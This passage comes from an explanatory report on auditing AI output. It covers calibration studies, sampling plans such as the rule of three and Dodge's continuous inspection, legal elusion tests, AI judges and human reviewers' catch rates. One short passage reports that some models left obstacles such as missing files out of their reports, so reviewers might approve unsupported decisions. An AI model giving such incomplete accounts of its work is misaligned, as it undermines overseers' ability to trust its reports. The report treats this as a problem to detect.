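Measurements from 2026 are mixed and depend on the task and the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without special knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always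 stating 25% gives 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, scored 0.367. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model that answers more questions correctly has an advantage. Even so, an office shouldn't take a model's confidence figures at face value if the model does worse than the guesser.

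Calibration is much worse when models predict whether they will succeed at long or difficult tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. Thirteen were unclear or already solved. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%).

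The estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems where it had estimated at least a 75% chance of success, but only five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the estimates to decide where to start, but not to predict which problems the model would settle. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes.

Part of this overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the problems with high estimates will include many where it was too optimistic. An office that releases only its highest-scoring outputs makes a similar selection, so it should measure accuracy among those outputs rather than rely on the average over all outputs.

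AI agents show the same overconfidence on other work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) reports that some agents predicted success on 77% of tasks but succeeded on 22%. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made afterward, even though the agent had less information, but the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration.

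Models also adjust their confidence too little for the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average. Higher confidence was associated with higher accuracy, more strongly in models that reason before answering. Models that don't reason first stated a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for reasoning models, so an office using them has fewer confidence thresholds to choose from.

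On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is almost no help in predicting whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of identifying which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. Average confidence also differed widely and consistently between models, so an office that uses two AI systems shouldn't apply the same confidence threshold to both without testing each one.

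High confidence can still be reliable on a particular task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that no model it tested was well calibrated overall when filling gaps in proofs. But at the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's stated confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy, and Claude 4.5 Opus's was within five. An office could safely use that level as a threshold for GPT-5.2 on similar proofs, but a lower threshold would let through many more errors than you would expect from its stated confidence.

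### Unfamiliar inputs

A confidence score that works on familiar cases can fail when the inputs change. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions about many cultures, in those cultures' own languages. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. GPT-5.2, the best calibrated, still had an average gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An office that calibrated a system on its English correspondence could be badly misled if it then used the system for customers abroad.

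The river predictor failed in the same way. At the ten stations outside its training data, where at least a third of its predictions were wrong, routing by plain confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days to review.

EcoTrust has a safeguard that compares each day's measurements with the training data. If they differ too much, it treats the prediction as having at least a 50% chance of error. At the ten new stations, the safeguard flagged every day, so the reviewer had to check every prediction. With a perfect reviewer, checking everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. The safeguard correctly detected that the rivers were unfamiliar, but it couldn't identify which predictions were wrong. A system that sends everything to review needs local data before it can reduce the reviewer's work.

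Such a safeguard also misses changes that don't affect the inputs. Suppose the office extends its refund period from 30 days to 60. The claims look the same as before, so the safeguard doesn't flag them, but an AI system that still applies the old rule will confidently refuse claims it should approve. The office should therefore distrust its old thresholds when its policy changes.

### Confident errors and missing information

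Even on familiar inputs, some wrong outputs have high scores. In the clinical audits, between 16% and 26% of the verdicts were wrong even in the half each system was most confident about. To release refund decisions unchecked, the office needs a score that reliably identifies those with at least a 98.5% chance of being right, because the break-even error rate for refunds is 1.5% with a perfect reviewer.

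Raising the threshold enough to catch a confident error also sends every correct output with the same or a lower score to review. In the ten-summary example, catching the error at 93% confidence takes four more checks, which is still worthwhile. If one such error were among 500 correct summaries with similar scores, catching it would take more than 33 hours of checking and save 20 minutes.

An AI system can also leave out the fact that would have made a reviewer suspicious. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, these models mentioned obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, less often than GPT-6 Astra did. Suppose an agent can't open the delivery record for a refund claim and decides from the customer's letter alone. If its report doesn't mention the missing record, a score based on the report will probably be too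 high, and a reviewer who reads only the report may approve the decision.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Another approach is to score the whole run instead of the final report. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a simple model on signals from every stage of an agent's work, including how its confidence changed along the way (*Agentic Confidence Calibration*, 2026). Across eight benchmarks, the model predicted success better than the methods they compared it with. For a missing file, an automated test may be enough, because the log of the run will usually show that the file didn't open. The office can then send every decision with a failed step to a reviewer, however confident the agent says it is.

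## Measuring error rates by auditing a sample

Even with a good confidence score, an office has to check a random sample of the decisions it releases without review to find out how many are wrong. Suppose the office uses the score to select 100 of the 300 weekly refund decisions for review, and the reviewer finds eight errors. If the score works, fewer than 8% of the 200 unreviewed decisions should be wrong, but no one can tell from the reviewer's results whether the true figure is 0.1% or 4%. Checking the least confident of those 200, or the ones customers complained about, would probably overstate the error rate.

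Suppose the office audits 25 of the released decisions a week and finds four errors in eight weeks. The best estimate of their error rate is 2%, which is above the break-even rate of 1.5%, so these decisions may be worth checking after all. But any true rate from about 0.5% to 5% could plausibly have produced four errors in 200 audits. If the rate is 2%, showing that it exceeds 1.5% would take about 2,100 audits, or 105 hours of work, which isn't worthwhile when checking all 200 decisions each week would gain only 200 minutes a week. Choosing wrongly wastes little time when the error rate is close to break-even, so audits are most useful for detecting rates that are far from it.

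### When an audit finds no errors

A sample with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the rate were any higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. A clean sample therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications.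 The approximation works well for samples of more than 30.

In the search model, a check is worth starting only when the error rate is above about 0.85%. Showing that a system is below this threshold takes 352 audits with no errors. Even a system comfortably below the threshold will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 17% chance of passing. An office that had planned to allow for one error would need about 560 audits.

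The table shows how many audits the imaginary office would need, all finding no errors, before it could leave each kind of output unchecked. The calculation uses the break-even rates for a perfect reviewer.

| Output | Break-even rate | Clean audits needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 20% | 14 | 1 hour |
| Refund decisions | 1.5% | 199 | 10 hours |
| Contract clauses | 0.5% | 598 | 299 hours |

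The rule of three gives a cautious upper limit on the error rate, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that basing further decisions on such limits to be conservative may backfire. In the earlier example of a system update, 50 audits that found no errors lowered the expected error rate for refunds to 0.7%, so the office could stop checking. If the office had used the rule of three's limit of 6% instead, it would have kept checking.

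But the 0.7% assumes the office was right that the error rate was either 0.5% or 7.5%. If it had considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the expected rate after 50 clean audits would be 1.9%, still above the break-even rate. An office should use good evidence from similar systems if it has any; otherwise, it needs more audits.

Adding several upper limits together gives an even more cautious estimate, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a contract has three AI-written parts, and 300 audits of each part find no errors, which puts an upper limit of 1% on each part's error rate. Adding the limits gives 3% for the contract. But if all three rates really were 1%, all three samples would be free of errors only about once in 8,000 tries.

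### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Often an office only needs to know whether a batch is good enough to release, not its exact error rate. Factories decide this by acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more defective items than a limit set in advance. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, developed a version meant to protect the buyer with as little inspection as possible.

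In an example from the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, an inspector checks 51 items from a batch of 500 and accepts the batch if no more than five are defective. This plan accepts about 96% of batches with a 5% defect rate and about 20% of batches with a 15% defect rate. Distinguishing defect rates of 5% and 8% equally well takes a sample of 226, nearly half the batch.

In many plans, the inspector checks every remaining item in a rejected batch and replaces the defective ones. This limits the average share of items that are still defective after inspection. If the inspector samples 50 items from each batch of 2,000 and rejects the batch when more than two are defective, that share peaks at about 2.7%, when 4.5% of incoming items are defective. If 10% of incoming items are defective, the inspector rejects almost nine batches in ten, and the share falls to about 1.1%. These figures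 assume that the inspector finds every defect, so an office whose reviewer catches 60% of errors can't rely on them.

### Checking more after an error and less after a clean run

AI output often arrives continuously rather than in batches. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) summarises a plan for continuous production that Dodge published in 1943. The inspector starts by checking every item. After a set number of good items in a row, the inspector checks only a random fraction, and returns to checking everything as soon as one of those items is defective.

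Suppose the office checks every refund decision until 50 in a row are right, then checks one in ten. If the reviewer catches and corrects every error in the decisions checked, the long-run results would be as follows.

| Error rate before checking | Share of decisions checked | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The office doesn't need to know the error rate in advance, because the amount of checking adjusts to it. At any steady error rate, no more than about 2.2% of decisions go out wrong.

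The error rate may not be steady, though. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan then guarantees a different limit. In the refund example, suppose the AI system is right whenever the office checks everything and wrong whenever it checks only one in ten. On average, nine of every 60 decisions, or 15%, would be errors that get through.

Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes a plan that the US Census Bureau used to control clerical errors in coding and punching cards. The plan guarantees a limit on the long-run average share of cards with errors, even if the error rate fluctuates. For example, a supervisor might check one card from each group of ten until finding a third error. If that error comes on or after the 100th card checked, sampling starts again. If it comes on the 40th, the supervisor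 checks every card in the next 60 groups to make up the difference from 100. In the long run, at most 2.7% of cards still contain errors.

Girshick adds that quality can be very uneven even when the average is acceptable. If errors cluster, a long clean run may be followed by a stretch of bad output that passes before sampling detects it. Checking a larger fraction reduces this risk but takes more time when the work is good. One solution is to sample more after bad results and less after good ones.

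An office can also keep the sample size the same and change how many errors it tolerates. In a scheme from 1969, the inspector checks 20 items per batch and normally accepts one defect. After rejecting a batch, the inspector accepts none until a batch passes. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the formulas behind these figures:

| Plan | Accepts a batch with 2% errors | Accepts a batch with 8% errors |
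|---|---|---|
| Always allow one error | 94% | 52% |
| Never allow an error | 67% | 19% |
| Switch between the two | 92% | 28% |

Switching between a lenient and a strict plan accepts nearly as many good batches as the lenient plan alone and far fewer bad ones, without extra checks. The US military's standard also allows smaller samples after a good record. For a batch of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a tolerated defect rate of 1.5%, it normally requires 125 checks, but only 50 under reduced inspection.

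### Dividing audits between groups

A purely random sample can waste audits on outputs that all give the same result. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and takes a random sample from each. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide the sample. A group's share should be proportional to

*N* × *S* / √*c*

where *N* is the number of items in the group, *S* is the standard deviation of the audit results (how much they vary), and *c* is the cost of one audit. If errors in some groups matter more, *N* is multiplied by the harm that one error does. For results that are either right or wrong, *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when half the items are wrong.

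The office's 600 weekly summaries include 60 from meetings with bad sound. Errors appear in 30% of those 60 summaries and about 2.2% of the other 540. Suppose the office wants to estimate the overall error rate and can audit up to 100 summaries.

| | Good sound | Bad sound |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (*N*) | 540 | 60 |
| Standard deviation (*S*) | 0.147 | 0.458 |
| *N* × *S* | 79.6 | 27.5 |
| Audits in proportion to numbers | 90 | 10 |
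| Audits under Neyman's rule | 74 | 26 |

Neyman's rule reduces the standard error, the estimate's typical error, from 2.0 percentage points to 1.8. Using the rule, the office could have matched the precision of the proportional sample with about 79 audits. If auditing a bad-sound summary took four times as long, because the auditor had to listen to the recording, that group's score would halve and the split would be 85 to 15. If errors in those summaries also did twice as much harm, the score would double and the split would return to 74 to 26.

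The rule requires the office to know how much the results vary before it has audited anything. An office that believed a group had no errors would set *S* to zero and never audit that group, so it would never find out if it was wrong. Every group therefore needs some audits at first.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns during the audit how to divide human checking among tasks. An AI model predicts the answer for every item at low cost, and people supply the correct answer, or label, for some of them. The method measures how much the human answers vary beyond what the AI's predictions can explain. It then assigns the next label to the task where that label could plausibly improve accuracy most for its cost. Because the method allows for uncertainty, it still assigns some labels to tasks that have few so far.

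In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the method's expected error was 3.4% above that of the ideal allocation, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. It matched the equal split's accuracy with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5%, partly because the allocation rule uses the square root of the remaining variance. The hardest question had about ten times the remaining variance of the easiest, so it justified only about three times as many labels. Ye and colleagues found larger gains in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied. An office whose tasks are broadly similar would lose little by dividing its audits equally.

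### Auditing the discard pile

Lawyers have used sampling for years to check what software leaves out. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents the other side has requested, and a large case can involve millions of files. In technology-assisted review, software learns from lawyers' decisions and predicts which other documents match the request, and nobody reads most of the documents it predicts don't match.

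An elusion test uses a random sample of the documents predicted to be irrelevant to estimate what share of them are responsive. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) call this share the elusion rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, reports that US courts described the test in *City of Rockford* (2018) and *Deal Genius* (2023). The test is popular when responsive documents are rare, because a sample of the whole collection would have to be very large to include enough of them, according to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II* by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence.

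The test can be badly misleading on its own. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example with five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as not, and nobody read the other four million. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 responsive ones, which suggests that 80,000 are missing. Recall, the share of responsive documents that the review found, appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%.

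This calculation assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. Suppose samples show that only 90% of the documents they marked as responsive were responsive, and that 40% of those they rejected were also responsive. The review would then have found 225,000 responsive documents and missed 380,000, so its recall would be 37%.

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a real case with a similar gap, a study of 45,004 documents from an opioid company's archive that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. A team of 24 people used software to review the collection. A sample of the documents they discarded contained no responsive ones, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then read 1,000 documents chosen at random from the whole collection and found 73 responsive ones. By that measure, the team's recall was 64%. With only 73 documents, this figure could be off by about 11 percentage points either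 way, but it is clearly far below 100%. People had read the missing documents and wrongly rejected them.

Courts have begun to require broader samples. In an insulin-pricing case in April 2025, a US magistrate judge rejected a proposal to rely on an elusion test and ordered sampling from the full set of documents. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, has advised plaintiffs in that litigation, but the arithmetic in his example is sound regardless. Ahmadia and two co-authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

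An office should therefore audit outputs that reviewers have approved, as well as those that nobody checked. Auditing approved outputs helps estimate the catch rate, *d*, and may also deter reviewers from skipping checks. If the refund reviewer finds eight errors a week and the office estimates from audits that five more remain among the approved decisions, *d* is 8/13, or about 62%.

### Using AI to reduce the number of audits

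An AI judge can examine far more outputs than people can, but it is sometimes wrong. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SCALE for deciding when a person should check its verdicts. The user specifies an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one. For each item, SCALE chooses whether to consult the AI judge, a person, or the judge and then a person. It stops once the evidence for one of the two rates is strong enough.

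Suppose the office wants to know whether an error rate is 1% or 5%, and its AI judge flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. A flag alone is weak evidence for the higher rate, because it is only 1.26 times as likely at 5% as at 1%. If a person checks the flagged output and confirms the error, the evidence for the higher rate becomes about four times stronger. If the output is right, the evidence for the lower rate becomes 1.3 times stronger. Finding that an unflagged output is right strengthens the evidence for the lower rate by only about 1%. Checking flagged outputs is therefore usually a better use of people's time.

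In Ham and colleagues' simulations, which varied the cost of human review, SCALE cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. It cost up to 39% less when the test had to be more reliable. The savings were small when human review was very cheap or very expensive.

The method relies on knowing how often the AI judge is wrong. If the judge in the example missed half the errors instead of a fifth, the office would trust unflagged outputs too much. When the judge's error rates are unknown, Ham and colleagues start with a pilot in which both the judge and a person assess every item. The pilot must include outputs the judge would not flag.

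### A simulation of food-benefit errors

Checking only flagged cases can miss a whole class of errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a percentage of all benefits.

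The simulation compares three ways of checking cases before payment. In the first, AI looks for inconsistencies in each file and staff check only what it flags. In the second, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest ones for errors. In the third, staff check the AI's flags first and then search unflagged cases in order of risk. The table covers the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that start at or above 6%.

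| Strategy | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk-based review | 25 |
| AI flags, then unflagged cases | 26 |

Correcting only the errors that the AI system flagged brought the error rate below the 6% target in California but not in Massachusetts, where staff ran out of flagged errors first. The system can detect that a caseworker copied a wage incorrectly from a payslip, but not that an applicant has a job that appears nowhere in the file. Where risk-based and combined review both reached the target, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

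Much of that difference comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags are correct. He also assumes that staff take five minutes to check a flag and correct 80% of the real errors they check. Without a flag, they are assumed to take ten minutes to search each part of a case and have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it. Nobody has measured how well AI performs this task. Combined review remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative assumption Chohlas-Wood tried. The result for AI flags alone varied more, from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions, depending on which errors AI could detect.

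The simulation was possible only because state auditors already review a random sample of SNAP cases every month. They re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information, so they can find income that the original files omitted. Auditors who only reread the files would have missed the same errors as the AI system. Likewise, an office auditing its meeting summaries needs to compare some of them with the recordings.

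### Auditors make mistakes too

The rule of three is valid only if the auditor finds every error in the sample. In the Redgrave study, the expert whose judgements served as the standard changed his mind about ten documents he had marked as not responsive, after he saw the AI tool's reasoning. If those ten are counted as responsive, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Cameron points out that nobody knows whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, because no second expert checked.

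If an auditor misses 12% of errors, showing that a rate is below 0.85% takes about 400 clean audits instead of 352. False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. An auditor who wrongly marks 1% of correct outputs as errors would report three or four in a sample of 352 even if the AI system were perfect. The office should therefore have a second person confirm each reported error. It can also mix approved and rejected outputs in the sample without labelling them, since auditors may be less critical if they know that every output has already passed.

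### When the system changes after the audit

An audit measures the error rate of the system and inputs that the office had at the time. EDRM/Duke Law warn that when lawyers add new documents to a collection, their earlier statistics may no longer apply. WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (2026) advises planning for ongoing quality control to catch inconsistent reviewers and changes in the model's behaviour.

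An office doing ten audits a week would need 35 weeks to complete 352, and its AI supplier might update the model several times in that time. A small continuing audit is still good at detecting large changes. If an update raised the error rate for refunds from 0.5% to 7.5%, the office would have a 54% chance of finding an error in the first week and a 90% chance within three. A rise from 0.5% to 1% could go unnoticed for months. After a known update, the office can return to checking everything until it has another clean run, as Dodge's plan requires after an error.

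### Errors too rare to sample

Random audits provide little reassurance about disasters. In the contract example, about one clause in 2,500 leads to a lawsuit. A sample would need about 7,500 clauses, or 75 weeks' output, to have a 95% chance of including such a clause. Reading them would take 3,750 hours, and the auditor might recognise the fault without realising it would lead to a lawsuit.

The office loses 251,000 minutes to a lawsuit and spends 30 checking a clause. To show that the risk of a lawsuit is too low to justify the check, even if the reviewer would catch every error, the office would need about 25,000 clean audits, which is almost five years' worth of clauses. Besides drawing on other firms' experience, the office can test the AI system on deliberately difficult contracts. These tests can show that a serious failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary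 work.

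## How many AI errors human reviewers catch

The calculations for the imaginary office assume that a reviewer catches 60% of errors. This catch rate, *d*, can vary even for the same reviewer, who may catch most wrong dates but few misapplied rules, and may catch fewer of both after months in which the AI system has rarely been wrong. An office therefore has to measure *d* for each kind of work, and again when the work or the AI system changes.

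Some reviewers lack the knowledge to spot an error. Those who have it can still miss errors through over-reliance or because errors are rare, and these two causes need different remedies. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a machine's wrong output when the reviewer's own judgement or a check would have corrected it. Rarity matters because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, even without advice from a machine.

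### Accepting the machine's answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a claim about it, and the participant marked the claim right or wrong. The researchers had written the claims, so they knew which were false. Four of the seven claims that counted towards the results were false, so people can't have missed errors because errors were rare.

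The catch rate depended on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's claims, so it can't show how many participants would have misread the definitions anyway.

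Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a claim as wrong. They missed more errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct claims, which suggests that the extra work made them reluctant to reject anything. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for other characteristics of the participants. That reluctance is a problem for an office where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct them.

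The best predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had described in a survey a week earlier. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than people who liked it. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct claims, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly because most claims in the test were wrong.

An office whose AI makes few errors might get the opposite result. Suppose a sceptic rejects ten percentage points more of the wrong outputs than an enthusiast does, and ten points more of the right ones. When four of seven claims are wrong, the sceptic is 1.4 points more accurate. When only 4% of outputs are wrong, as with the office's refund decisions, the sceptic is 9.2 points less accurate. Before choosing sceptical reviewers, the office would need to know how many correct decisions they reject as well as how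 many errors they catch.

### Does paying reviewers help?

Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect. Money did matter in a series of maze experiments by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023). In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. If so, over-reliance should fall when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable.

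In one study, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the screen highlighted the AI's route, because a wrong route had to pass through a wall. A written list of turns, such as "left, up, right", was no better than no explanation. The 15 people who saw the highlighting turn blue after the route crossed a wall never accepted a wrong suggestion. In the smallest mazes, highlighting made no difference, probably because solving the maze was about as easy as checking the route.

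In another of the experiments, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in half of the session and 50 cents in the other half. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when earning 50 cents.

The two bonuses rewarded extra care very differently. Beck and colleagues paid £0.75 each to the most accurate 10% of participants, an average of 7.5 pence per person for checking ten tables. Someone who took extra care over one table could expect to earn almost nothing for it. In the maze experiment, each extra correct answer earned a guaranteed 50 cents, and everyone could compare that with the one-cent rate.

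Effort was also more useful in the mazes. Anyone who follows a route for long enough will find the wall it crosses, but someone who has misunderstood a definition can study an emissions table for an hour and still miss the error. Beck and colleagues mention the small bonus and the difficulty of the task as possible explanations. Neither team varied the reward and the difficulty together, so we can't tell which mattered more. An office could reasonably expect rewards to help with errors that its reviewers know how to find, and training or a clearer source document to help with the others.

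### Doctors who changed their minds

The maze and emissions experiments count every accepted error, including those that the participant couldn't have found alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured over-reliance more strictly. In that study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first on their own. They then saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

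The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But even with this help, they were no more accurate than the AI system by itself.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. Apparent support also made physicians more willing to accept good advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time with apparent support and 34% without it.

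The citations may not have caused the drop from 92% to 35%. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and a physician who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have rated its citations generously. Questions on which textbooks seem to favour the wrong answer may also be harder. With only 48 cases, the percentages are imprecise. Still, the drop is large enough that an office whose AI system cites sources should measure *d* separately for errors that come with a plausible citation.

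### Missing what is rare

The second cause of a low catch rate is that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, people look at a screen full of letter Ls and say whether there is a T among them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that untrained people may miss 40% or more of the Ts when one screen in ten or fewer contains one. In the paper's own experiment with 141 students, the share of Ts found minus the share of false alarms fell from 56% when half the screens had a T to 40% when a tenth did, though the letters were no harder to see. The experiment didn't involve AI.

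*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People became much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't change consistently. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably different from novices.

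The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than 1.8 standard deviations, though its direction is hard to doubt. Small studies found larger effects than big ones, which often happens when journals prefer striking results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Some of this reluctance is sensible. Suppose an odd phrase is nine times as common in wrong summaries as in right ones. If half of all summaries are wrong, a summary with the phrase has a 90% chance of being wrong. If 10% are wrong, the chance is 50%, and if 1% are wrong, it is about 8%. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should stop reporting the phrase when errors become rare. Similarly, in the search model, the best length for a check gets shorter as the error rate falls.

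Reluctance to report possible errors becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with the office's contract clauses. A reviewer who speaks up only when an error seems more likely than not will miss many that were worth reporting.

### When more reviewers make it worse

Adding reviewers can fail to reduce missed errors if they all hesitate over the same cases. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. The miss rate rose when the researchers used the majority answer of seven students for each picture.

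A majority vote increases whichever tendency is already more common. If each of three people independently has a probability *a* of spotting a cancerous cell, the probability that at least two of them spot it is

*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*)

A majority vote is right more often than a single student when each student's accuracy, *a*, is above 50%, and less often when it is below. If *a* is 48.9%, a majority of three is right 48.4% of the time, and a majority of seven about 47.6%. These figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, because real students differ from one another and find the same pictures hard.

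The result counts against majority voting, but not against using a second reviewer. If two independent reviewers each catch 48.9% of errors, an office that acts when either one raises an alarm would catch 74%. It would also get more false alarms, and in practice it would catch fewer than 74% of errors because reviewers often miss the same ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on having two people search the same images have had mixed results.

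### From pictures to text and code

These experiments used letters, luggage, cells and other images, while most reviewers of AI output read text or code. Part of the effect probably carries over, because people stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and a reader who expects to find no errors in a report may well do the same.

The reluctance to report a doubtful case may carry over less well, because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when the experimenter told people after each image whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In an experiment where people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces, participants missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback.

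Without feedback, people who sort things into categories sometimes widen a category as examples of it become rare, and start including milder cases. A reviewer who looks for overstatement in meeting summaries, and never learns which cases she missed, might respond to a better AI system by objecting to ever smaller exaggerations. She would then spoil correct summaries more often, rather than miss more wrong ones. A programmer gets more feedback, because some missed bugs eventually cause a failure, but it arrives late.

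The emissions experiment also shows that people can miss most errors of some kinds even when errors are common. Students missed half of the rare cancer cells, but an office's reviewers may miss a different share of rare errors. A catch rate that the office measured when its AI system was often wrong may also no longer hold after the system has improved.

### The value of a check when both rates fall

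If the catch rate does fall along with the error rate, a check becomes less valuable both because there are fewer errors to find and because the reviewer misses a larger share of them. In the invented example below, a check takes one minute, an uncaught error wastes 150 minutes, and an upgrade to the AI system cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%. The last column assumes that the reviewer, who now rarely finds an error, also catches a smaller share of them.

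| | Before the upgrade | After, same catch rate | After, lower catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*p*) | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate (*d*) | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Harm prevented per check | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 0.75 minutes |
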